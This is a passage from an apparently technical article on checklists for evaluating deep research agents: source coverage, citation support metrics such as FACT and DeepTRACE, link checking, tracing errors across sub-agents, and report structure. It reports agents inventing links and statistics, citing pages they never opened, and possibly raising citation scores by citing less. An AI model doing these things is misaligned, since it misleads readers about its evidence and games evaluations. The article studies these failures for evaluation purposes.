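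A developer can make use of this variation with a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose two runs each find 20 relevant sources and have 10 in common. The estimated total is then

$$\frac{20 \times 20}{10} = 40$$

and the two runs together have found 30 of the 40. The method assumes that the runs are independent. Two runs of the same model with the same search engine will tend to find the same prominent pages, so the true total is probably higher. But if the runs barely overlap, that is a clear warning that neither has covered the field.

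When no complete list of relevant sources exists, a search can still be tested on whether it finds a few known ones. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a literature survey, checked its keyword searches against 45 papers already on file, and the searches found 29 of them. According to the survey, this isn't an independent estimate of recall, because some of those papers had helped to shape the searches. A user could test a research agent by listing five sources that any good report should include and withholding the list until the search is over.

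Expert lists are an imperfect standard, however. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) used a model to rate the references in 250 computer science papers, and the model judged only 51 percent at least moderately relevant to the paper's topic. Some of the others were standard citations for software or well-known methods. Authors were also 2.5 times as likely as the best automatic rankings to choose their own or a co-author's work. An agent that misses half of such a list may therefore miss little that matters to the reader.

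Sahu and colleagues also widened a narrow search by following the references in the papers already found, which raised recall from below 20 percent to above 80 percent. The higher recall required a pool of about 10,000 candidates, far more than an agent can read, and the system had the full text of the paper whose references it was looking for. With the best ranking, the first 100 candidates contained only 22 percent of the references. Still, it is easy to add a checklist item on whether the agent looked at the sources that its best sources cite.

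Checks on source coverage should come before the writing starts. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested a small model that runs on a laptop. The model cited about 40 percent of the right papers when it had to find them and about 60 percent when it was given them all, so it left out some of them during the writing. Repairing the finished text made the citations more accurate, but it also removed some of the right sources, and a score combining accuracy and coverage didn't improve.

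### Coverage trees

A list of sources doesn't show whether the report used them to cover the topic. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage with trees built from Wikipedia links. Each tree starts from one article and follows links up to three steps away, with up to 50 links from the first article and five from each later one. Each task uses ten of the main branches, and a model writes a broad research question about them without naming the details. An LLM judge then checks whether the report covers each of the roughly 300 connections in the task's tree.

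Breadth measures how many of the ten branches the report covers, weighted equally, while depth gives more credit for following a chain of connected facts. The overall score is the square root of their product, so a weakness in either lowers it. Of 16 agents, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 57.04 percent overall, 53.09 for breadth and 61.91 for depth. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.53 percent with its own web search and 47.94 percent in the team's research software, mostly because it covered more branches. So the way an agent organizes its search can greatly affect coverage, even with the same model.

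Three experts also rated 72 of the reports. Their rankings agreed much better with the tree score (a correlation of 0.83) than with a simple count of the connections covered (0.60). This is a good reason to check coverage branch by branch, since a report can have a high total and still cover nothing in one branch.

The percentages depend heavily on which model builds the tree. Claude Opus 4.8 built the original trees. When Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 build new ones for ten tasks, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 56.84 to 40.20 percent, although it still ranked first of the four models tested. The agent never saw the tree, and a good report may leave out many of the tree's 300 connections on purpose, so a score of 57 percent doesn't mean the reader missed 43 percent of what they needed.

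### Spreading the searches from the start

A developer can also reduce gaps by choosing the first queries more systematically. Wonnink (2026), in *Improving Completeness in Deep Research Agents through Targeted Enrichment*, built an agent called HERO that writes several times as many queries as it needs and then selects a relevant, varied set. A query much like one already in the set adds little, so HERO tends to choose one on a different aspect of the topic. After the first results come in, it writes follow-up queries to fill the gaps.

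On 100 questions from real search logs, HERO's reports contained 67.63 percent of the key points found in pages that users had clicked on. The best earlier system, GPT-Researcher, had 64.67 percent. Wonnink took GPT-Researcher's figure from earlier work and acknowledges that HERO's newer models probably account for some of the gain. HERO's reports also contradicted more of the key points, 2.34 percent compared with 1.42 percent.

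An ablation comes closer to isolating the effect of query selection. When queries were picked at random from the same candidates, coverage fell from 66.0 to 60.7 percent. But the ablation used only 20 questions, and scores varied across them with a standard deviation of 17 to 21 points. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, larger than the 5.3-point drop. Choosing varied queries takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but this experiment can't show that it improves coverage.

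## Checking citations

Good sources help a reader only if the agent's claims come from them. An agent can read the right annual reports and still cite the wrong one for a figure, or write the figure from memory and add a plausible link. A checklist needs several items to catch these errors, because a citation that passes one check can still fail another.

| Check | Question about each claim | Who can settle it |
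|---|---|---|
| Presence | Does the claim have a citation, if it needs one? | Code finds sentences without citations, and a model judges which of them need one |
| Existence | Does the link lead to a real source? | Code, except for pages that block automated visitors |
| Access | Did the agent open the source? | Code, using the trace |
| Support | Does a passage in the source say what the claim says? | Code can confirm that a quoted passage is on the page, but a model or a person has to compare it with the claim |
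| Reliability | Is the source a good authority for this claim? | A model with search, or someone who knows the field |

Each check is stricter than the one above it, and most of the checks that take little work come first. This order makes sense because there is no point in comparing a claim with a page that never existed. The main exception is a page that has disappeared since the agent read it. Its link fails, but a checker can still compare the claim with the copy in the workspace.

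### Claims that need a citation and lack one

A program can list every sentence without a citation, but many of those sentences don't need one. For example, "Ping An raised its dividend in 2023" needs a source, but "The next section compares dividends" doesn't. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) have a model judge whether a sentence needs a citation before they test anything else.

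Citation recall, the usual measure of missing citations, is the share of claims needing a source that are supported by their citations. It counts only the claims the report makes, so unlike search recall, it doesn't require a list of everything the report should contain. A claim that needs a source lowers citation recall if it has no citation or if its citations don't support it. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims.

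Suppose a section on dividends contains ten claims that need a source. Six have a citation that supports them, one has a citation that doesn't, and three have none. Precision is 6/7, or 86 percent, and recall is 6/10, or 60 percent. If the agent deletes the bad citation, precision rises to 100 percent and recall stays at 60 percent. A checklist that covers only existing citations therefore rewards an agent for citing less.

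Precision and recall can differ widely. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares systems on AstaBench-ScholarQA-CS2, a set of questions about scientific literature. GPT-5 with search had a precision of 67.8 percent and a recall of 45.6 percent. Gemini 3 Pro with search had 68.5 and 29.4 percent. But Ai2 ScholarQA, a fixed sequence of steps built on Claude Sonnet, reached 92.4 and 81.2 percent, so low recall isn't inevitable.

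The evidence for an uncited or misattributed claim may already be in the agent's workspace. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes a citation error, where the report cites a source that doesn't support the claim, from an attribution gap, where the agent had a supporting source but didn't cite it. Fixing an attribution gap only requires adding a link to that source.

### Invented links and dead ones

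A link can fail because the page has gone or because the model made up the address. A link to a page that once existed suggests that the agent had a source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separated the two cases with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.

Their program requested each address. If the request failed, it looked for an archived copy from any date. It counted the link as dead if it found a copy and as invented if it did not. It did not count "forbidden" messages as failures, because nearly all of those pages opened in a real browser.

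They ran this on about 23,000 links that ten systems had produced for the DeepResearch Bench tasks.

| System | Links | Failed (%) | Invented (%) | Dead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
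| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

Gemini's agent cited 113 links per report, of which about 15 were probably invented. OpenAI's agent cited 41, of which one or two were probably invented. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models with ordinary search, at 10.7 percent against 4.8. But they compared only two agents, and Gemini's supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent did better than most of the models with ordinary search, so the higher rate reflects Gemini's agent more than deep research agents in general.

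The authors describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, which seems doubtful because a real page that the archive never saved also counts as invented. That could easily happen to a PDF deep inside an insurer's website. "Likely invented" is therefore a better label for a checklist than "invented". A later study, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), uses the same archive test with a similar caveat and adds an "unknown" category for links it can't classify.

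Link failure rates also vary by subject. Among 168,021 links from three newer models answering experts' questions, 5.4 percent failed in business and 11.4 percent in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 4.0 percent in mathematics and 17.4 percent in medicine.

### Letting the agent repair its links

The same team turned the test into a small tool called urlhealth and gave it to three models answering 435 questions. The models could check each link and replace the bad ones before finishing.

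| Model | Failed links without the tool (%) | Failed links with the tool (%) | Unclear with the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 20.2 |

The improvement is real but probably smaller than this suggests. In the paper's more detailed breakdown, 0.6 percent of GPT-5.1's links were dead and another 1.8 percent were likely invented, 2.4 percent in total. The breakdown covers every link a model proposed, so it may include some that the model later dropped. The unclear links mostly lead to pages that are behind paywalls or block programs. When the team opened 600 of them in a real browser, 11 percent were dead. If that share holds for GPT-5.1, another 2 percent of its links didn't work.

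The models may also have improved their rates partly by citing less. GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question in the main experiment and 11 with the tool, although the set-ups differed in other ways. A developer who adds a link check should therefore measure citation recall before and after.

GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, ran the check but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5 percent of its final links didn't work. Having the software reject flagged links is safer than leaving the decision to the agent.

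Invented links may be becoming less common. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 2,159 links from GPT-5.4 failed. Checking links is still worthwhile because it takes so little computation.

### Sources the agent never opened

A real link can still come from the model's memory rather than from a source the agent retrieved. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), which describes agents built for earth science, reports an audit of a literature review in which an agent cited 21 DOIs, the permanent identifiers of scientific papers. Seven did not appear in any of the agent's search results. The paper's system now compares every DOI in the output with the sources the agent retrieved.

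*Wayfinder* (2026) applies a similar rule to an agent's memory. The system saves a document only if the agent cited it and its identifier appears in a tool's output. This filters out invented documents, but a document that appeared only as a title and snippet in a list of results still passes. To confirm that the agent opened the document, the program has to find a successful fetch in the trace.

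*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) uses this stricter test in a benchmark. Its evaluators receive a list of every page the agent visited. They check that the list includes any sources the agent had to cite, and that the information in the finished document could have come from the visited pages. This is meant to catch agents that answer from memory without browsing.

A program that makes this comparison will produce false alarms if it treats two versions of one address as different pages. It should strip out tracking codes and follow redirects before it flags anything.

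### A traceable claim without support

Suppose the insurance report contains this sentence, with a link to page 23 of Manulife's annual report: "Manulife's earnings in Asia grew by 12 percent in 2024, mainly because of mainland China." The example is invented, but an agent could easily write one like it.

FS-Researcher's checklist has two citation items for a finished section, which check whether any claim lacks a citation and whether the citations are in the right format. The sentence passes both. It would also pass stricter traceability checks, because the link works, the trace shows that the agent opened the report, and the page number leads to the right passage. That passage reads, "Core earnings in Asia rose 12 percent, led by Hong Kong."

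The figure is right, but the explanation is wrong, which is what matters here because the user asked about each insurer's potential in the Chinese market. Every traceability item passed because none involved comparing the two sentences.

One way to catch this is to split the claim before judging it. *Dr.Credit* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to divide a claim into its separate factual statements and check whether the supplied sources directly support each one, without using outside knowledge. Here the model would have to check the 12 percent and the role of mainland China separately.

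The ban on outside knowledge matters because a claim can be true and still lack support. In another case from *From FAIR to AWARE*, an agent stated that an inland city was about 392 kilometres from the nearest coast. The number was roughly right, but it wasn't in the data the agent had received. A checker that relied on plausibility would have approved it.

Searching the page for the figure isn't enough either. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) studies papers written by research agents, where the results files can hold thousands of entries and many contain the same value for different quantities. An annual report has the same problem on a smaller scale. A search for "12 percent" might find the growth in premiums, the return on equity or the dividend increase.

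### How FACT measures support

The standard way to measure support across many reports is FACT, the citation half of DeepResearch Bench. Du and colleagues designed it to run without human graders:

1. An LLM judge reads the report and lists each factual statement together with the web address cited for it.
2. If several statements with the same address describe exactly the same fact, the judge keeps only one.
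3. A tool called Jina Reader fetches each page and converts it to text.
4. The judge reads the text and decides whether it gives enough evidence for the statement. The only possible answers are "support" and "not support".
5. A program calculates two scores from these answers.

For a task *t*, let *N*ᵤ be the number of pairs of a statement and an address, and *N*ₛ the number that the judge marked as "support". Over a set of |*T*| tasks, the scores are

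$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t}\frac{N_{s,t}}{N_{u,t}}, \qquad \text{effective citations} = \frac{\sum_t N_{s,t}}{|T|}$$

A report with no cited statements gets a citation accuracy of zero. Accuracy is averaged across tasks, so each task counts equally, however many citations its report has. If one report has two citations that both hold and another has 100 of which 50 hold, citation accuracy is 75 percent, although only 52 of the 102 citations hold.

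The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was tested on a sample of 100 pairs. It agreed with people on 96 percent of the citations they considered supported and 92 percent of those they considered unsupported. That is accurate enough for an average, but it still gets a fair number of individual citations wrong. If 83 percent of a system's citations are good, these rates imply that nearly one in five of the citations the judge flags as unsupported is actually supported. A checklist should therefore have the agent reread the passage before it deletes a claim.

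In the 2025 results, Perplexity's deep research agent had the highest accuracy of the four agents, at 90.2 percent, and OpenAI's had the lowest, at 78.0 percent. Some simpler systems were more accurate, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search at 93.7 percent, while others were much less accurate, such as Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro at 39.4 percent.

FACT does not check uncited claims, because the judge lists only statements that have a URL. An agent can therefore raise its score by citing only claims it is sure of.

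### Unsupported citations in a report that passed

FS-Researcher shows how many unsupported citations can remain when a self-check covers only whether citations are present and correctly formatted. Zhu and colleagues tested it on DeepResearch Bench with three models. The last column gives the approximate number of unsupported citations, calculated by dividing the number of supported citations by the accuracy to get the total, then subtracting the supported ones. The figure is approximate because accuracy is an average over tasks.

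| Model in FS-Researcher | Supported citations per report | Citation accuracy | Unsupported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 113.23 | 60.04% | about 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 139.91 | 76.17% | about 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.67 | 78.20% | about 16 |

These reports had presumably passed both citation items, yet with GPT-5, two in five citations still failed.

According to Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5 tends to group several citations at the end of a paragraph, so the judge may pair a statement with a source cited for a different one. For example, a paragraph might make three claims, each supported by a different source, with all three links at the end. If the judge pairs every claim with every link, only three of the nine pairs hold, and citation accuracy is 33 percent even though every claim has a source that supports it.

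In the same comparison, LangChain's Open Deep Research, which also ran on GPT-5, had an accuracy of only 34.74 percent, the lowest of the systems with a score. This result fits the same explanation, but the model could equally be misreporting its sources, and nobody seems to have separated the two causes. A developer could do so by judging the stacked sources together. If they jointly support the claim, the agent only has to move the links; otherwise, the claim itself has a problem. *Dr.Credit* uses its prompt both on single sources and on all the sources cited for a claim.

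Stacking citations at the end of a passage is a fault even when they support every claim in it, because the reader may have to open three pages to check one figure. A checklist can prohibit this by requiring each citation to follow the claim it supports.

### Why accuracy figures differ so much

*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, reports citation accuracy of roughly 40 to 80 percent for deep research agents. The team put 303 questions to public products in August 2025, 168 of them on debated topics and 135 from experts in various fields.

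Their method uses two tables with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the citation table *C*, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the support table *F*, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the report cites it there. Multiplying the tables cell by cell leaves the citations that are correct:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum C \odot F}{\sum C}, \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C \odot F}{\sum F}$$

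In the paper's example, a response has seven citations, four of them correct, so its accuracy is 4/7. There are ten source-statement pairs in which the source supports the statement, and the response cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10. Thoroughness is stricter than citation recall because a claim that three sources support gets full credit only if it cites all three. Most readers need only one good source, so thoroughness is a poor target for a checklist.

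| System, August 2025 | Citation accuracy (%) | Citation thoroughness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| You.com Deep Research | 72.3 | 83.5 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1 | 13.2 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0 | 9.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3 | 27.1 |
| You.com ARI | 39.3 | 96.8 |

Perplexity's agent had 90 percent accuracy in FACT and 58 percent in DeepTRACE, while Gemini's had 81 and 50 percent. The two tests used different questions and judges, and the products may have changed in the months between them. DeepTRACE's judge, GPT-5 by default, agreed only moderately with human annotators on whether a source supports a statement, with a correlation of 0.62 on 100 examples.

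Some other DeepTRACE results look odd. For three of the seven systems in its deep research comparison, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones add up to exactly 100 percent, which would be unlikely for two separate measures. The paper also gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3 percent in its table and 40.3 percent in its text. I would be wary of the ranking, though a wide spread between products seems likely.

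### Relevant pages without the right facts

Onweller and colleagues ran the same research agent with 14 models, which makes the comparison fairer. For each citation, they tested whether the link worked, whether the page was about the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. The table covers eight of the 14 models.

| Model | Link works (%) | Page is relevant (%) | Page supports the facts (%) |
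|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

Cited links nearly always lead to a working page about the right subject, but the page may not support the claim. A reader who opens a few links may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the citations are sound, and an agent that checks its own citations by topic will make the same mistake. The checklist item should name the figure, date or cause that the checker has to find on the page.

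Newer models didn't reliably do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 below GPT-5.2. Developers have since released several generations of models, but these results give no reason to assume the problem went away.

Part of the failure rate may come from how the test assigns citations. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. If the citation was meant to cover only the last sentence, the test counts several failures for that one citation. But a reader can't tell which sentences it was meant to cover.

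The same team varied how much research the agent could do. With at most two tool calls, the cited pages supported the stated facts for 78.6 percent of GPT-5.4's citations and 80.0 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's. With 150 calls, the figures were 16.7 and 57.9 percent. The average drop is about 42 percentage points, which the paper reports as "42%". The rates of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92 percent throughout.

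The authors think the models match facts to sources less reliably as they gather more material. Longer research may also lead to reports with more sentences per citation, which would lower their scores under the assignment rule. The starting figures are probably noisy too, since a report based on two tool calls can't contain many citations. Still, GPT-5.4 had already fallen to 45.9 percent at ten calls. Extra searching improves source coverage but seems to make the support check more necessary.

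### Which sub-agent introduces the error

In a system with several agents, a fact may pass through three or four summaries before it reaches the report. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors back through NVIDIA's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three systems that led DeepResearch Bench's open-source ranking in May 2026.

Their method starts with a faulty sentence in the report and compares it with everything that the agent which wrote it had received. The sentence can fail in four ways:

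- Nothing in the agent's input fully supports it, which makes it a hallucination.
- The support comes from input that had no citation.
- The input had a citation, but the sentence has none.
- The sentence has citations, but they don't cover all the input it relies on.

If the sentence passes all four tests, the agent copied the error from one of its inputs. The method then repeats the comparison for the agent that wrote that input, and so on until it finds an error or reaches an original page.

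| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors that began with the main agent | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Hallucinations, as a share of all errors | about 31% | about 11% | 95% |

TrajectoryKit ranked third for report quality, but its citation recall was 7.1 percent. It runs on a small model, gpt-oss-20b, and often attached a precise made-up statistic to a source that didn't contain it. MS-Agent also had low recall, in some reports because it cited its notes by their internal numbers instead of citing the sources behind them. A program could catch this error by rejecting any citation that isn't a web address or a saved source.

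The share of errors attributed to the main agent is probably too high. Tracing starts at the end of the chain and stops at the first error found, so when the main agent makes a mistake, any earlier ones are missed. When the team sampled each agent's output directly, they found mistakes in 31 percent of sentences from AI-Q's main agent and 71 percent of sentences from the researcher agents that supplied its notes.

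Agents that worked on one document at a time were the most reliable, with error rates from 0.9 to 14.9 percent, compared with 62 percent for the AI-Q component that summarizes all the results of a search together. An agent that copies the relevant passage when it first reads the page is therefore less likely to make a mistake than one that reconstructs it later from a summary.

Hirsch and colleagues tested two fixes based on this in AI-Q, on 50 tasks. One replaced the researchers' notes with passages copied from the pages they cited. The other added an instruction to the main agent not to use information without a citation.

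| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | RACE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| With copied passages | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| With the added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

The gains in recall are only slightly larger than the scores' standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so they could be noise. The gain in precision from copied passages seems somewhat more reliable. Neither change noticeably lowered the quality score, so there is little reason not to try them.

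All of this relies on an automatic judge, which gave the same verdict as human annotators on 76 percent of 50 sentences. The judge is accurate enough to show which agent needs improvement, but not to settle a dispute about a single sentence.

### Whether the source is reliable

A page can support a claim and still be a bad source. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, 18.2 percent of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, compared with less than 1 percent for the other two models, even though the questions came from experts. A Reddit thread may be good evidence of what policyholders complain about, but not of whether an insurer is solvent.

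A checklist should assess a source's reliability separately from whether the source supports the claim. The prompt in *Dr.Credit* tells the model to ignore a source's authority when judging support. Otherwise, the model may accept a citation because the publisher is respected, even if the cited page doesn't contain the fact.

Reliability also depends on where a source got its information. *LaunderBench* (2026) tests whether agents notice this by showing them search results labelled with the website each came from and the other results it cites. A judge then classifies whether the agent's answer states the key value as established fact, hedges it, explains that it rests on a single unverified source or on sources that cite each other, or doesn't commit to it. Those categories would work well in a checklist. If the agent finds that four articles on Manulife's market share in China all cite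 one blog post, it should write that the figure comes from a blog post.

The agent can look for confirmation of a doubtful claim elsewhere. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) includes instructions for a model that must decide whether a document's main claim is real. The model must search for the specific numbers, dates and named studies, and check that the institution behind the document exists. It must not reject a claim just because the claim is unfamiliar. Such a rule might have prevented the false alarm about Obsidian's Bases plugin.

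Code can list the website behind each citation and flag those that belong to the company under discussion, but it can't show whether the source suits the claim. For example, Manulife's annual report is the best source for its dividends but a weak one for its prospects.

### A claim ledger

Agents need to record the results of these checks. Rasheed and colleagues point out that the structured memory in current agents is designed for deciding what to search for next, and is little help in finding the evidence behind a finished claim. A claim ledger keeps that evidence with the results, in a workspace file with one row for each claim that gives its source, the passage it rests on and a verdict.

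The verdicts below come from a prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports. The rows are invented.

| Claim | Source | Passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manulife's earnings in Asia grew by 12 percent in 2024 | Annual report, page 23 | "Core earnings in Asia rose 12 percent, led by Hong Kong" | Supported |
| Mainland China was the main cause of that growth | Annual report, page 23 | The same sentence | Contradicted |
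| Ping An's dividend rose every year from 2020 to 2024 | Annual reports for 2022 to 2024 | Three dividend tables | Partial |
| AXA's solvency ratio is 216 percent | Investor page that would not load | None | Insufficient material |
| Allianz has the best reputation of the ten insurers | None | None | Not cited |

The agent's next step depends on the verdict. It should correct a contradicted claim and narrow a partially supported one to what the passage covers, which here means three years of dividends. If the material is insufficient, it should look for another copy of the source before giving up. Under the prompt in *CompareDR*, a failure to retrieve a page doesn't count as a contradiction. For an uncited claim, the agent should search its saved sources and then the web, and remove the claim if neither search finds support.

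The same prompt makes the judge give two verdicts, one on the citation and one on the fact. The first uses only the sources cited in the report, while the second may use any available evidence. If another page shows that AXA's ratio is 216 percent, the fact passes but the citation still fails. With a single verdict, the judge might pass the claim because of the new page and leave the reader with a link that doesn't support it.

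The agent should fill in the source and passage when it first reads the page, since working from one document produces the fewest errors. Code can then confirm that the passage appears word for word in the saved copy. The quotation should include a sentence or two of context, because even copied passages can mislead without it, as about 4 percent did in AI-Q.

Storing the passage also greatly reduces the text a model must read to check support. A report like the ones FS-Researcher produces with GPT-5 has about 189 citations. Reading a full page of 10,000 tokens for each one would take 1.9 million tokens, while reading passages of 200 tokens takes under 40,000. A person who checks a sample of the rows also saves time by reading passages instead of pages.

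If the agent changes "rose 12 percent" to "rose sharply, driven by China" while polishing a paragraph, the old verdict in the ledger no longer applies. The software should therefore clear a claim's verdict whenever the wording changes, and mark the report as finished only when every row has a verdict.

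## Checking the report's structure and format

A report can have a good source behind every claim and still not be what the user asked for. It may lack a required table, leave a question unanswered or run to twice the requested length. In DEFT, departures from the specification made up about a tenth of all failures. Most checks for these departures are easy, but a report that passes them may still be poor.

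As with the task list, the agent should check the report against the request rather than its own outline. A developer can have the agent list the request's requirements before writing, then compare both the outline and the finished report with that list.

### What a script can decide

One FINDER task asks for a paper on how the need for closure, a preference for firm answers over ambiguity, affects people's acceptance of misinformation. It has five formal requirements:

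| Requirement | What a script can decide | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6,000 words | The word count, once the developer has decided whether references count | Whether some of the text is padding |
| Eight parts, from abstract to references | Whether each heading is there with text under it | Whether the "results" section contains real results |
| Citations in APA format | Whether each citation has a name and a year and matches an entry in the list | Unusual cases, such as a web page with no author |
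| At least 30 references from peer-reviewed journals | The number of different entries | Whether each journal is peer-reviewed |
| Academic and precise language | Almost nothing | Nearly all of it |

The "results" heading is risky because an agent that has only read papers has no results of its own. It can summarize other people's findings there or invent a study. The checklist should specify what belongs in the section as well as require that it exist.

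A length requirement can also lead an agent to repeat itself. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* describes a report on AI in schools that had to be at least 10,000 words long. The agent, OpenManus, presented the same UNESCO and OECD guidelines in the methodology, results and discussion, with slightly different wording each time.

Scripts are good at checking reference lists. They can confirm that every citation number has an entry, that every entry has a citation and that no URL appears twice. But if the agent cites the same annual report as both a web page and a PDF, a script will probably count two sources.

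Some layout requirements are just as easy to check. In another FINDER task, the user wanted a single table with six columns, including the device, the metal and the paper cited. The agent spread this information over several sections, so readers had to piece each entry together. A script that looked for a six-column table would have caught this.

### What needs judgement

Yes-or-no questions can be hard to answer. The general rubric in *Dr. Bench* (2025) gives a report two points for having an introduction, a body and a conclusion, and another two for showing "deep understanding of complex issues". A script can almost settle the first question, but experts might disagree about the second.

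The insurance report that FS-Researcher wrote after ten gathering sessions gives capital ratios for eight insurers in one sentence, from about 137 percent for Manulife to about 280 percent for Prudential plc. A script could list abbreviations such as LICAT and GPCR and check whether the report explains them, but it wouldn't detect that the ratios come from different regulators' formulas. Readers need to know this to interpret the comparison, because Manulife's lower ratio doesn't show that it is weaker.

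*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 50 tasks. An LLM judge scores each report from 1 to 10 on 101 items, grouped into seven dimensions. Of these items, 66 cover whether something is present wherever it should be, and 35 cover how well it is done.

Checking structural coherence includes checking whether the conclusion draws the body together without adding new claims. A script can find the conclusion, but a model has to compare it with the rest of the report. Checking analytical soundness includes checking whether the argument moves from evidence to conclusion without gaps. Checking request fulfilment includes checking whether the report states its scope, assumptions and limits. Deep research agents did particularly badly on scope, so it deserves its own checklist item.

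The table compares three models with and without web research. Information integrity comes from a separate check of claims and citations against the sources.

| System | Format and style | Structural coherence | Analytical soundness | Request fulfilment | Information integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no search | 8.11 | 7.11 | 5.74 | 4.96 | 2.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 7.41 | 6.53 | 5.56 | 4.66 | 5.90 |
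| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 7.92 | 6.89 | 5.70 | 5.08 | 2.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, deep research | 7.17 | 5.89 | 5.31 | 4.51 | 5.96 |
| GPT-5.2, no search | 8.02 | 7.20 | 6.21 | 5.54 | 2.11 |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 7.94 | 7.13 | 6.05 | 5.50 | 5.57 |

All three models wrote better-formatted reports when they did no research, but those reports were much worse sourced. Han and colleagues suggest that outside material can make the argument less clear. GPT-5.2 also judged the first four columns, so its own scores there may be too high, but the other two models show the same pattern.

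The dimensions did little to bring LLM judges' scores closer to experts' in a study by Han and colleagues, which compared five judges with experts on 45 reports. When the judges gave only an overall grade, their scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with the experts' scores. Adding the dimensions and the detailed items raised this to 0.64, and the judges agreed less with one another. The correlation rose to 0.73 when the judges also received an expert-written list of what a good report on that particular task must contain. Two experts' scores had a correlation of 0.81 with each other.

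These correlations are noisy because each task had only three reports, but they suggest that a developer gains little by adding general questions about quality. An item such as "Does the report explain why the insurers' capital ratios can't be compared directly?" is probably more useful than "Is the analysis rigorous?"

### Writing one section at a time

Zhu and colleagues tested a version of FS-Researcher whose Report Writer used the same kind of notes but wrote the whole report at once, instead of drafting and checking one section at a time.

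| RACE score | Section by section | In one go | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | 54.44 | 45.64 | −8.80 |
| Comprehensiveness | 51.96 | 47.06 | −4.90 |
| Readability | 51.26 | 46.46 | −4.80 |
| Instruction-following | 52.14 | 50.50 | −1.64 |
| Overall | 52.76 | 47.63 | −5.13 |

The reports written in one go still did most of what the request asked, so they would probably have passed a checklist of required parts. They fell short mainly in analysis. According to Zhu and colleagues, such reports tend to read like lists of facts, a fault their "so what" item for each section is meant to catch.

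The real drop is probably smaller because, as in the workspace ablation, the two versions ran on different numbers of tasks. Compared with the full system's scores on ten tasks, the overall drop is about 3.6 points, and insight falls by 6.6 points instead of 8.8.

It is also unclear how much the section checks contributed. An agent that writes in sections returns to its notes more often and uses more computation on the text, which could improve the report even without a checklist.

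### Longer and denser reports

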